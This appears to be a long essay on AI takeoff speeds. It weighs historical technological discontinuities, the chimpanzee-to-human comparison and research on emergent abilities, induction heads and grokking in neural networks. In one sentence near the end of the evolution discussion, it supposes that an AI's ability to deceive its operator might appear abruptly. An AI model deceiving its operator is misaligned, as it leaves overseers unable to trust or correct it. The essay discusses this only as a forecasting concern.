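If the AI gradually becomes more reliable and the person checks its work less and less, the roughly 600-fold gain comes in several steps, perhaps over years, though the last step is still a factor of seven. But some work doesn't allow spot checks. A driver who has to be ready to brake at any moment can't look at the road one second in ten, and a bank may refuse to let any payment go out unchecked until it trusts the system with all of them. In such work the whole gain comes at once, and the faster the machine has become by then, the larger the gain.

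### Different tasks have different thresholds

Crossing a threshold in one task has only a small effect on an economy with thousands of tasks. Translation, bookkeeping and chip design probably need different levels of ability. If AI reaches those levels at different times, its total usefulness will rise fairly steadily, even if each threshold is sharp.

Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal value. AI can't do a task at all until its general ability reaches that task's threshold, and then it does the task perfectly. General ability rises by ten points a year. If the thresholds are spread evenly over 100 points, AI takes over ten tasks a year for ten years. If they are spread over only two points, it takes over all 100 within about ten weeks. In both cases, ability rises at the same rate, the thresholds are equally sharp, and no improvement is larger than any other.

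The time it takes to cross all the thresholds is their spread divided by the speed of progress. Davidson calculates his three-year forecast in a similar way. He measures the spread between 20% and full automation in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Davidson's case | Spread, in factors of ten | Factors of ten gained per year | Time |
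|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | half a year |

The spread varies eightfold between his extreme cases and the speed only fourfold, so uncertainty about clustering accounts for more of the range.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* separates what AI could do from its impact, which depends much more on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. Even if the abilities arrived together, their impact could be spread out, because some companies would adopt AI in the first month and others after five years. Christiano expects these delays to shorten gradually, with AI of intermediate power taking less time to deploy than current AI but more than powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks much of the delay is legal and bureaucratic, and that it need not shrink steadily as AI improves.

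One reason to expect clustering is that AI has to compete with people. Even if nature has no special level of intelligence, humans dominate the world, so an AI might suddenly become much more valuable when it goes from not quite competitive with them to slightly better. AI Impacts calls this the human-competition threshold. It finds the argument weak because people differ widely in skill, so AI passes them at different times. Even compared with one person, an AI will be better at some tasks and worse at others. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

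A switch from people to machines can also look more dramatic than it is. Say an accountant completes 50 tax returns a week, and a program that costs the same improves by one return a week. When the program reaches 51, the firm replaces the accountant. The program's share of the work goes from nothing to everything, but the firm's output rises only from 50 to 51. There is a large jump only if something kept the firm from switching earlier. For instance, the program might already be fifty times cheaper than the accountant but not quite accurate enough for a client. Once it meets that client's standard, the cost of a return falls by 98% in a day. But clients have different standards, so how suddenly the average cost falls depends on how far apart those standards are.

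The more troubling reason for clustering is that many tasks can share a requirement. Suppose again that the 100 thresholds are spread over 100 points, but that 60 of the tasks, evenly mixed among the rest, also need long-term memory, which the AI doesn't have. After seven years its ability is high enough for 70 tasks, but it can do only 28 of them, having gained four a year, because the other 42 need memory. When the AI gets this missing gear, all 42 become possible at once, so thresholds that were scattered now act as a cluster. The jump equals ten and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, just enough for AI Impacts to record it as a discontinuity.

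If people find a clumsy workaround that gives half the value of each blocked task, the AI delivers the equivalent of 49 tasks before memory arrives, gained at seven a year, and 70 afterward. The workaround shrinks the jump to three years' worth of progress, because it leaves less to gain when memory arrives and makes the earlier trend steeper.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important shared requirement is general intelligence. Human brains evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other humans, yet the same brains can build spaceships. He infers that one core ability can make progress possible in many fields at once. Whether human evolution supports this is a separate dispute, but if he is right, spreading AI over thousands of tasks would do little to smooth its progress. Christiano instead expects AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, becoming a little more useful at each one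 every year.

### The cruxes

The likely size of a jump depends on how much the parts of an AI system need one another, how closely the thresholds for different tasks cluster, whether people can foresee a threshold, and whether they have substitutes for whatever is missing. Any one of these factors can smooth progress considerably by itself. If the parts don't need one another much, early versions are useful, and if the thresholds are far apart, it hardly matters that each is sharp. A very large jump therefore requires nearly all four factors to favor it.

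The two sides disagree about how much companies can foresee, partly because they disagree about which stage AI has reached. Soares suggested in 2021 that, for Christiano, AI's counterpart to the Wright brothers' first airplane was AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. On that view, the remaining work is the long and difficult process of making the technology profitable. In Yudkowsky's view, there are still large insights to find, and the first AI with real general intelligence could appear without a commercial precedent. Companies already know roughly what to invest in if Christiano is right, but much of their money may be going into the wrong kind of AI if Yudkowsky is.

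The four answers are linked, because a single missing part could turn them all against the gradualists. If every important task needed that part, the parts would be complementary and the thresholds clustered. If it were also an idea nobody had thought of, people could neither foresee it nor build a substitute on purpose. Suppose each answer has an even chance of going against the gradualists. All four would do so one time in sixteen if they were independent, but one time in two if they always went together. Long-term memory, the part that current systems most plainly lack, fits this description only partly. Many tasks need it, but every developer knows that it is missing, and users have been working around its absence for years.

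## Evidence from past technologies and human evolution

If a very large jump needs several unusual conditions at once, such jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for them in 38 trends, from the height of the tallest building to the speed of a short message across the Atlantic. Ten events each put at least one trend clearly more than a century ahead of its previous course. Another 53 events caused smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too irregular to extrapolate.

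A jump may come from one large insight, from parts that only work together, or from a burst of effort in a field that few people had worked on, and counting jumps doesn't distinguish between these causes. A burst of effort is a less likely cause in AI, where companies already spend enormous sums, unless it goes into an approach that others have neglected.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data, and left about fifty cases unexamined or unfinished. Because they were trying to find jumps, their sample is heavily biased toward jumps.

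One researcher judged whether the trend before each measured jump had been regular enough to make the jump a real surprise, and if so called the jump "robust". Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps account for 14% of the progress in a trend. This fits Hanson's belief that most progress comes in smaller steps, especially since the researchers chose the trends for their jumps.

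The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump at some point. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8% of technologies. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 and found jumps in three, which gives his guess a little support. Sempere's figures still depend heavily on one person's quick judgments.

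In AI Impacts' sample, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. But AI has many abilities, and if fifty of them followed independent trends, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would jump in that time. Most such jumps might not matter much. A commenter on Sempere's post contrasts a jump in diagnosing cancer, which seems harmless, with one in predicting geopolitics, which seems more worrying.

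Another comment asks whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipbuilders could improve their ships year by year, but people who had never seen one would face all of those improvements in a single day. Progress that is smooth for the leaders can therefore be a sudden shock to people who have been cut off from it.

Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. Grace reports an average of 4.6 jumps in each of the 16 feature trends, counting the less robust ones, and 0.7 in each of the other 22 trends. The three trends that came closest to measuring value for money had none, although they were also especially hard to track. A ship's owner wants profit, and size is only one way to get it, so ships can stay far smaller than they could be until somebody decides to build a much larger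 one. By the same reasoning, an AI system's score on an obscure test should jump more easily than its usefulness to paying customers.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old pace.

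### The cases the method leaves out

AI Impacts leaves out the first appearance of a technology, such as the first roller coaster. A machine that does nothing until it gets its last gear would also count as a first appearance, so this exclusion might remove the cases that Rice's argument predicts.

The rule does less damage than it seems to, because a new kind of machine can still produce a jump in an older measure. Ships had carried messages across the Atlantic for centuries when the first telegraph cable opened in 1858, and the survey counts the cable as a jump of more than two thousand years. It doesn't count the Wright brothers' airplane of 1903, because its record of airspeeds begins with that plane. The airplane also couldn't immediately compete with ships or trains. In general, the rule excludes new machines that don't yet beat the old way of doing anything people were measuring, and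 most of these have little immediate effect.

For the same reason, AI Impacts expects any important jump from the first AGI to show up in an older, broader measure, but it concedes that its search may have missed very broad measures.

The method also subtracts the years that have passed from the size of a jump, which is less obvious but may matter more. A hundred years without progress followed by a hundred years' worth at once therefore counts as no jump. If a field stalled for decades because it lacked one part, then made up all the lost ground in the month when somebody supplied it, people at the time would see a missing gear at work, but the survey would not count it as a jump.

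### What caused the ten largest jumps

The table lists the ten events with the approximate size of each jump and the most likely reason for it. Grace acknowledges that several of the reasons are guesswork.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | A burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | One engineer's ambition |
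| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A land technology reached across the ocean |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The army gave up accuracy and payload for distance |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
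| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

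Of the ten jumps, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly depended on new science, and the bridge is a doubtful third case. Four came when something first became able to cross an ocean. The pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun seem to have come from bursts of effort on things few people had tried hard to maximize. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. The record therefore gives little support to the view that a jump needs a large insight, although the ocean crossings are examples of payoff thresholds rather than missing gears.

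Large insights also occurred without large jumps. Penicillin is among the most famous discoveries in medicine, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths when doctors began to use it. Doctors already had an effective treatment, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show that a large jump in performance can come from a follow-up to an insight rather than from the insight itself. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found one near that limit in a ceramic, a type of material hardly anyone had expected to work. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but it raised the record temperature by only as much as 26 years of progress at the previous rate, and that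 progress had been uneven. It also opened up a whole class of materials, and the next year a related ceramic took the record above 90 kelvin.

Intercontinental missiles are the clearest example of a threshold that someone could have foreseen. A ballistic missile coasts through most of its flight like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle with speed *v* lands at a distance of

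*R* = *v*²/*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is √(*gR*/2), so a missile that goes farther must also go faster. A range of 100 miles requires about 1,700 knots, already six times the speed of the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic in 1945. A range of 1,600 miles, enough for the shortest crossing, requires about 7,000 knots. Rockets could improve a little every year, but on the day they first crossed the ocean they were bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

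The Soviet Union's R-7 missile had its first successful test in August 1957. Grace calculates that such missiles cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. She adds that anyone who had watched rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump. AI forecasters could predict a similar jump if they knew AI's equivalent of the 1,600 miles.

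### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and guns

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The 1945 Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. All three explanations fit this jump to some extent. Nuclear fission was a recent discovery. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. A fission bomb also needs a critical mass of material, for much the same reason that Fermi's pile needed enough layers.

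A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass, so nobody could start with a tiny one and enlarge it year by year. The size of the gain in explosive power has a different cause, the energy in atomic nuclei.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts infers that nuclear weapons, too, were discovered after they were already worth building. Even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible until a few years before 1945, but once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant fraction of national income. AI is different because companies have known for years that AGI would be valuable. A new route to AGI could still come as a late surprise, as fission did.

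AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, which fits the argument from investment, though the evidence is weak. But a jump in a technical measure can shift power even when the cost of a given amount of damage hardly changes. If a city's defenders stop nine aircraft in ten, the city might survive ordinary bombing, but a single aircraft that gets through with a nuclear weapon could destroy it.

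Powered flight comes closer to a missing gear. An airplane needs wings that give enough lift, an engine light enough to carry and a way to steer. People had built gliders, but there was little of practical use between a glider and a working airplane. Flight was also a small field. Within a few years, the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light engine and worked out a method of control. In a crowded field, different groups would probably have made these advances at different times.

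It's hard to tell how much of the suddenness came from the small number of competitors and how much from the lack of useful halfway stages. Both changed after 1903, when many more people began building aircraft and even a mediocre airplane had some use. From then until 1976, the airspeed record had only one jump worth more than ten years of progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. A forecaster who compares AI to flight therefore has to decide whether AI is more like flight before 1903 or after it.

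The first airplane was also very poor, and the first nonstop Atlantic crossing came 16 years later. A missing gear may turn a useless machine into a weak one. One suggestion in a discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* is that the first version of a technology may be less terrible, or improve faster, when its inventors understand what they are doing. Manhattan Project scientists seem to have been less confused than those who worked on early lasers. If this pattern is real, researchers who stumble on general intelligence without understanding it should expect a weak first version. Flight was also raised in the discussion as a possible case of confused people making an important advance, so confusion need not prevent success.

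Guns improved more gradually. Early guns were in many ways worse than crossbows. By the fifteenth century soldiers had the arquebus, which did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use but fired more slowly and less accurately. Muskets and later rifles followed. AI Impacts looked into a suggestion that rifles loaded from the rear brought a jump in rate of fire, and found that other guns of the time fired about as fast. Armies had a reason to buy each version, so gunsmiths could earn a living while they developed the next one. Current AI models are similar, since customers already pay for versions with obvious faults. An AI approach that is useless until it is nearly complete would be more like flight.

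### From chimpanzees to humans

Human evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, and human brains are now three to four times as large, with much the same overall anatomy. Yet only humans have built cities and gone to the moon. Yudkowsky relied partly on this contrast when he suggested in 2008 that general intelligence may have a threshold.

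Evolution can't literally have been one gear short, so Yudkowsky allowed that the change may have been a cascade, in which each adaptation made others worth having. He also pointed to a burst of more sophisticated tools and art tens of thousands of years ago. That burst now looks less sudden, because archaeologists have found engraved ochre and shell beads in Africa that are tens of thousands of years older.

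If a few last changes did make the difference, Yudkowsky suggests in a passage that Rice quotes in *Missing gear for intelligence*, they may have let the brain model or control itself. Another possibility is that humans became more curious and used much the same brainpower for different purposes. In that case he would expect AI to become effective at an earlier stage than human evolution suggests, because programmers can choose what a system works on, and he would not expect a jump.

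Christiano replies that evolution selects for reproductive fitness, and being better at science does not give a chimpanzee more offspring. The tasks it faces have little to do with technology. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at building on one another's knowledge, but there was no selection pressure for those changes. Selection also doesn't favor traits for their benefits to distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though groups gain enormously. Fitness could therefore improve gradually for millions of years while technological ability, a side effect, rose abruptly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise smoothly.

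AI Impacts' survey gives this reply some independent support. Product features that were not the main purpose of the work had many more jumps than the other measures, and technological ability was not the main thing evolution selected for. AI Impacts adds that humans may not be unusually far ahead of earlier hominids at what evolution did select for, which was getting by physically and socially in the short term. If so, it should be possible to build a mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain that thinks like a human, only somewhat worse, although nobody has seen one because nothing selected for it.

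Christiano grants that the comparison would count against him if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability, because it would then suggest that tripling computing power, with a little fine-tuning, could transform what a mind can do. AI developers have since made much larger increases. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2, released the year before. According to comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, GPT-3's error in predicting text nevertheless stayed on the existing trend, though particular skills might have jumped.

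### Brains or culture?

Humans may owe much of their success to culture rather than to better individual brains, since a person raised without language or teaching would not invent physics. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope notes that nearly everything other animals learn dies with them, so they pass information to the next generation almost entirely through their genes. Humans also pass on some of their knowledge directly. Pope concludes that the human jump in capability came from this new channel between generations, and is therefore a poor guide to AI training.

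A simple calculation shows how much the channel can matter. Suppose each generation learns 100 things for itself and keeps a share *f* of everything the previous generation knew. The stock of knowledge eventually settles at

100/(1 − *f*).

In this example, brains stay the same and only the share of knowledge passed on varies. With no transmission, the stock of knowledge stays at 100 forever. If each generation keeps 90%, it rises to 1,000, and if each keeps 95%, it rises to 2,000. A population that starts with no inherited knowledge and keeps 95% gets halfway to 2,000 in about 14 generations, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms.

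AI developers can already pass accumulated knowledge from one system to the next. They train language models on a large part of what people have written, and they can reuse data, code and whole models when they build a new system. AI therefore can't repeat the human transition by acquiring culture for the first time. Long-term memory might have a similar effect, because a model that could keep and share what it learns might accumulate knowledge much faster. The human case is a reason to take such a change seriously, but it is weak evidence of how suddenly the change would come.

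### Would AI researchers miss a simple change?

Christiano's reply depends on AI researchers being less likely than evolution to overlook an easy improvement. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AI systems.

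For the first question, he considered why other animals have so little culture. He put a 40% chance on the main reason being that advanced culture isn't very useful to a species with weaker general and social skills. Experiments on copying give this some support. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the expected number of times it passes from one animal to the next doubles. A small gain in memory or attention might therefore make culture much more valuable.

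Ngo gave a 45% chance to the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, that culture would be useful but evolution did not select for it. A word is worthless to its first speaker if nobody understands it, and listeners may be unable to trust what they hear. But these obstacles can't be the full explanation, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to acquire. Human infants' ability to learn language, for example, looks very sophisticated.

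If culture is useless or out of reach until other skills are in place, abrupt progress might be a feature of intelligence itself rather than an accident of evolution. Ngo's figures for these two explanations add up to 55%. He imagined breeding monkeys for progress toward a technological civilization, and leaned slightly toward thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as human progress was. Christiano would expect it to be much smoother. Nobody can run this experiment, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuition.

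A reader took Ngo's two figures to mean that Christiano's reply had only a 15% chance of being right, since it seemed to need a yes to both questions. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. His post responded to a rebuttal of one piece of support for the main argument, and he thought such a narrow question should not change anyone's overall view much. Other readers found the first question confusing, because a yes also implies that a simple change can make an enormous difference. A yes supports Christiano's reply only if researchers find such changes early, before the rest of the system has become powerful.

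Ngo doubts that they will. He suspects that nobody would have predicted that chimpanzees could gain enormously from cultural learning if nobody had ever seen an example of it. AI researchers have overlooked things too. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. More recently, GPT-3 had been available for some time before people widely realized that it did much better on many arithmetic problems when asked to reason step by step. GPT-3's developers had not built in this simple change.

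Overlooking an idea may also lead to a larger jump in AI than in other technologies, because computing power keeps growing until researchers find the idea. Suppose an idea adds one unit of ability for every unit of computing power. Ability rises by 10 if researchers find the idea when they have 10 units of computing power, but by 1,000 if they find it when they have 1,000. Ideas and computing power are complements in this example. If they were substitutes, more computing power would make up for the missing idea and the jump would be smaller. Ngo thought ideas and computing power had probably been becoming more complementary in AI, as researchers relied less on built-in knowledge of particular tasks, but he was very uncertain.

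His last reason concerns how developers train neural networks. They choose a goal and a training method, and training determines the details, which nobody fully understands. Developers may also have to train on what is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. Intelligence would then be partly a side effect, as it was in evolution.

One commenter on the post considers the comparison with evolution misleading, because what developers aim for matters more than how skilled they are. The commenter argues that even clumsy developers would make gradual progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. The analogy is a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. His algebra improves suddenly only because he had been trying to learn physics all along. The argument seems right about companies, which sell their models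 and watch what customers will pay for. It is less clearly right about abilities that customers don't buy, such as deceiving an operator, which might still appear abruptly.

### The von Neumann argument

Wei Dai's comparison between John von Neumann and a typical professor avoids some of these problems, because both had human brains and grew up with human culture. Rice lists a similar comparison among apes. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with symbols far better than most other apes. But he picked up his first symbols as an infant, while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother, so his success may owe as much to starting early as to an unusual brain.

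Genetics suggests that Dai is right that the brains are similar but probably wrong that only a few changes made the difference. Geneticists have linked differences in intelligence to a great many variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Suppose there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and everyone has an even chance of getting the favorable form of each. An average person then has 5,000 favorable variants, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone four standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 30,000, has 5,200. That is 200 more than average, only 2% of all the variants, but it consists of many small advantages rather than two or three large ones.

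An AI project could reach the same result without a large insight, but it would need many small improvements that its rivals lacked. Dai suggests luck as one way to get ahead. Among billions of people, a few are bound to get lucky 200 times, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so one of them is much less likely to get far ahead through that much luck.

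## Evidence from neural networks: sudden abilities from smooth training

Researchers can train a neural network many times and save copies of it along the way, which is impossible with human evolution. Training also resembles innovation in small, even steps more closely than any historical case does. For a language model, a program measures how badly the network predicted the next word in some text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Some abilities still appear suddenly during training, so small steps of the same kind can produce a jump.

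### Abilities that appear with scale

The best-known examples come from comparing language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA models did not show the same jump until 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on more than the task.

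GPT-3 also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training goal was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3, so the task needed more scale rather than a new idea.

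Some techniques have thresholds too. Prompting LaMDA to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only when the model had about 100 billion parameters. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

Wei and colleagues also looked at loss on six of the tasks, meaning the average error in predicting text. The loss was already improving in small models whose test scores were still close to chance.

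### All-or-nothing scoring

This early improvement suggests that some of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of them do. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability *p*^*L*. With 50 steps, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from about 0.5% to about 60%.

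The table follows a series of models whose error rate per step halves with each generation.

| Generation | Each step right | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.3 | 73% |

The number of mistakes falls at a constant rate, while the share of tasks done correctly stays near zero for two generations and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the contrast look sharper, because on 100 questions the second model has a 60% chance of getting none right and would probably look just as incapable as the first.

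Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% involved one of two scores. One requires an answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probability it gave to the right option.

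A smooth score isn't necessarily a better measure. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that if the correct sum is 21, scoring by how far off each digit is penalizes 22 and 11 equally, although 22 is much closer. Wei and colleagues had already discussed strict scoring in 2022 and considered it an incomplete explanation of sudden abilities. It doesn't explain, for example, why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

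Even where the explanation is right, the jump may still matter, because many real tasks have all-or-nothing results. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person or to nobody. An AI system becomes useful for such tasks only above a threshold of accuracy, but a company that measures mistakes per step can anticipate when the system will reach it.

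Tasks also differ in length, which spreads out the thresholds. A model succeeds half the time on a task of *L* steps when its error rate per step is about 0.69/*L*, which is 1.4% for 50 steps and 0.14% for 500. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. Anyone with tasks of many different lengths would see a steady gain as the error rate fell.

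But a new skill could cut the error rate for all of them at once. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right, then learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes. It now gets 99% right, so its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to 60%. Checking its work would then be a missing gear, because the skill would be very valuable, but only to a model that could already almost do the steps.

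### Induction heads

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training. Transformers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a pattern. The first attaches some information about the previous word to each word. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text, and makes the same continuation more likely. For example, after one "Mrs Dursley", the network gives "Dursley" a higher probability the next time "Mrs" appears.

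Olsson and colleagues measured how well a network uses what it has just read by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th (a token is a word or part of one). Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the network typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period.

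Three experiments suggest that induction heads caused the gain, at least in small networks. Networks with one layer, in which one head can't feed another, never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer networks improved too, and deeper networks improved earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained networks made only of attention heads eliminated almost all of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads formed at about the same time as the ability improved.

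All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct token. The available measures also gave little warning. A direct test for induction heads showed them forming during the jump rather than well before it, and total loss showed only a small bump.

This is close to what Rice had in mind. No adjustment was large, and neither head can do this job without the other. A simplified calculation shows how such dependence makes learning sudden. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of two parts, and let ability be their product, *A* = *ab*, with a maximum of 1. Suppose training reduces the squared distance from full ability by changing each part in proportion to how much the change would help. Strengthening one part helps very little while the other is weak. If the two parts start out equal, then

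*dA*/*dt* = 2*A*(1 − *A*).

Ability that starts at a millionth of its final level takes 4.6 units of time to reach 1% of that level and 5.8 to reach 10%, but only another 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%. If the contributions of the parts were added instead of multiplied, learning would be fastest at the start. But even with multiplication, ability grows about tenfold every 1.15 units from the beginning until it nears its maximum, so a sensitive enough measurement would reveal the trend long before an ordinary test did.

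Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested for a missing part more directly. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which have copies saved throughout training. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful copy and inserted them into the copy just before it. The older copy then performed nearly as well as the newer one, so the rest of the network had been ready. But the two copies were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the other parts may not have been ready for long.

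### Grokking

A test score can also jump long after the ability behind it has formed. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment the numbers wrapped around at 97, and the network trained on half of all possible division problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It got hardly any of the other half right until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues call this delayed success grokking. The climb may have taken up to nine tenths of the run, but it looks more sudden in their graph because steps are shown on a logarithmic scale.

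In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a similar network does addition in which sums wrap around at 113. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums, and an epoch is one pass through that 30%.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Score on new sums |
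|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training answers. | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms. | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers fade. | Rises to nearly 100% |

The memorized answers fade because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. Once the rotation method works, the memorized answers are no longer needed, and dropping them makes the parameters smaller. The jump therefore came from removing memorized answers that were interfering with the method, not from adding a last gear.

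Nanda and colleagues found an early sign of the jump. They calculated the loss using only the parts of the network's output that belong to the rotation method, and this loss began to fall well before the network did better on new sums. But they knew which parts to keep only because they had already worked out how the finished network operated, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come. The delay also depends on a shortage of data. With enough training sums, the loss on old and new sums falls at the same time, though still sharply.

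### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Total loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns every skill suddenly, because it averages over so many skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, develop this into a theory. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. Larger networks learn more pieces, starting with the most frequently used. Suppose the *k*th most common piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1), for some positive number α. Once a network has learned the first *n* pieces, the loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to

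*n*^−α.

This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve researchers find when they plot the loss of real models against their size.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others, to show that the mechanism can work. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, but the average loss followed a power law.

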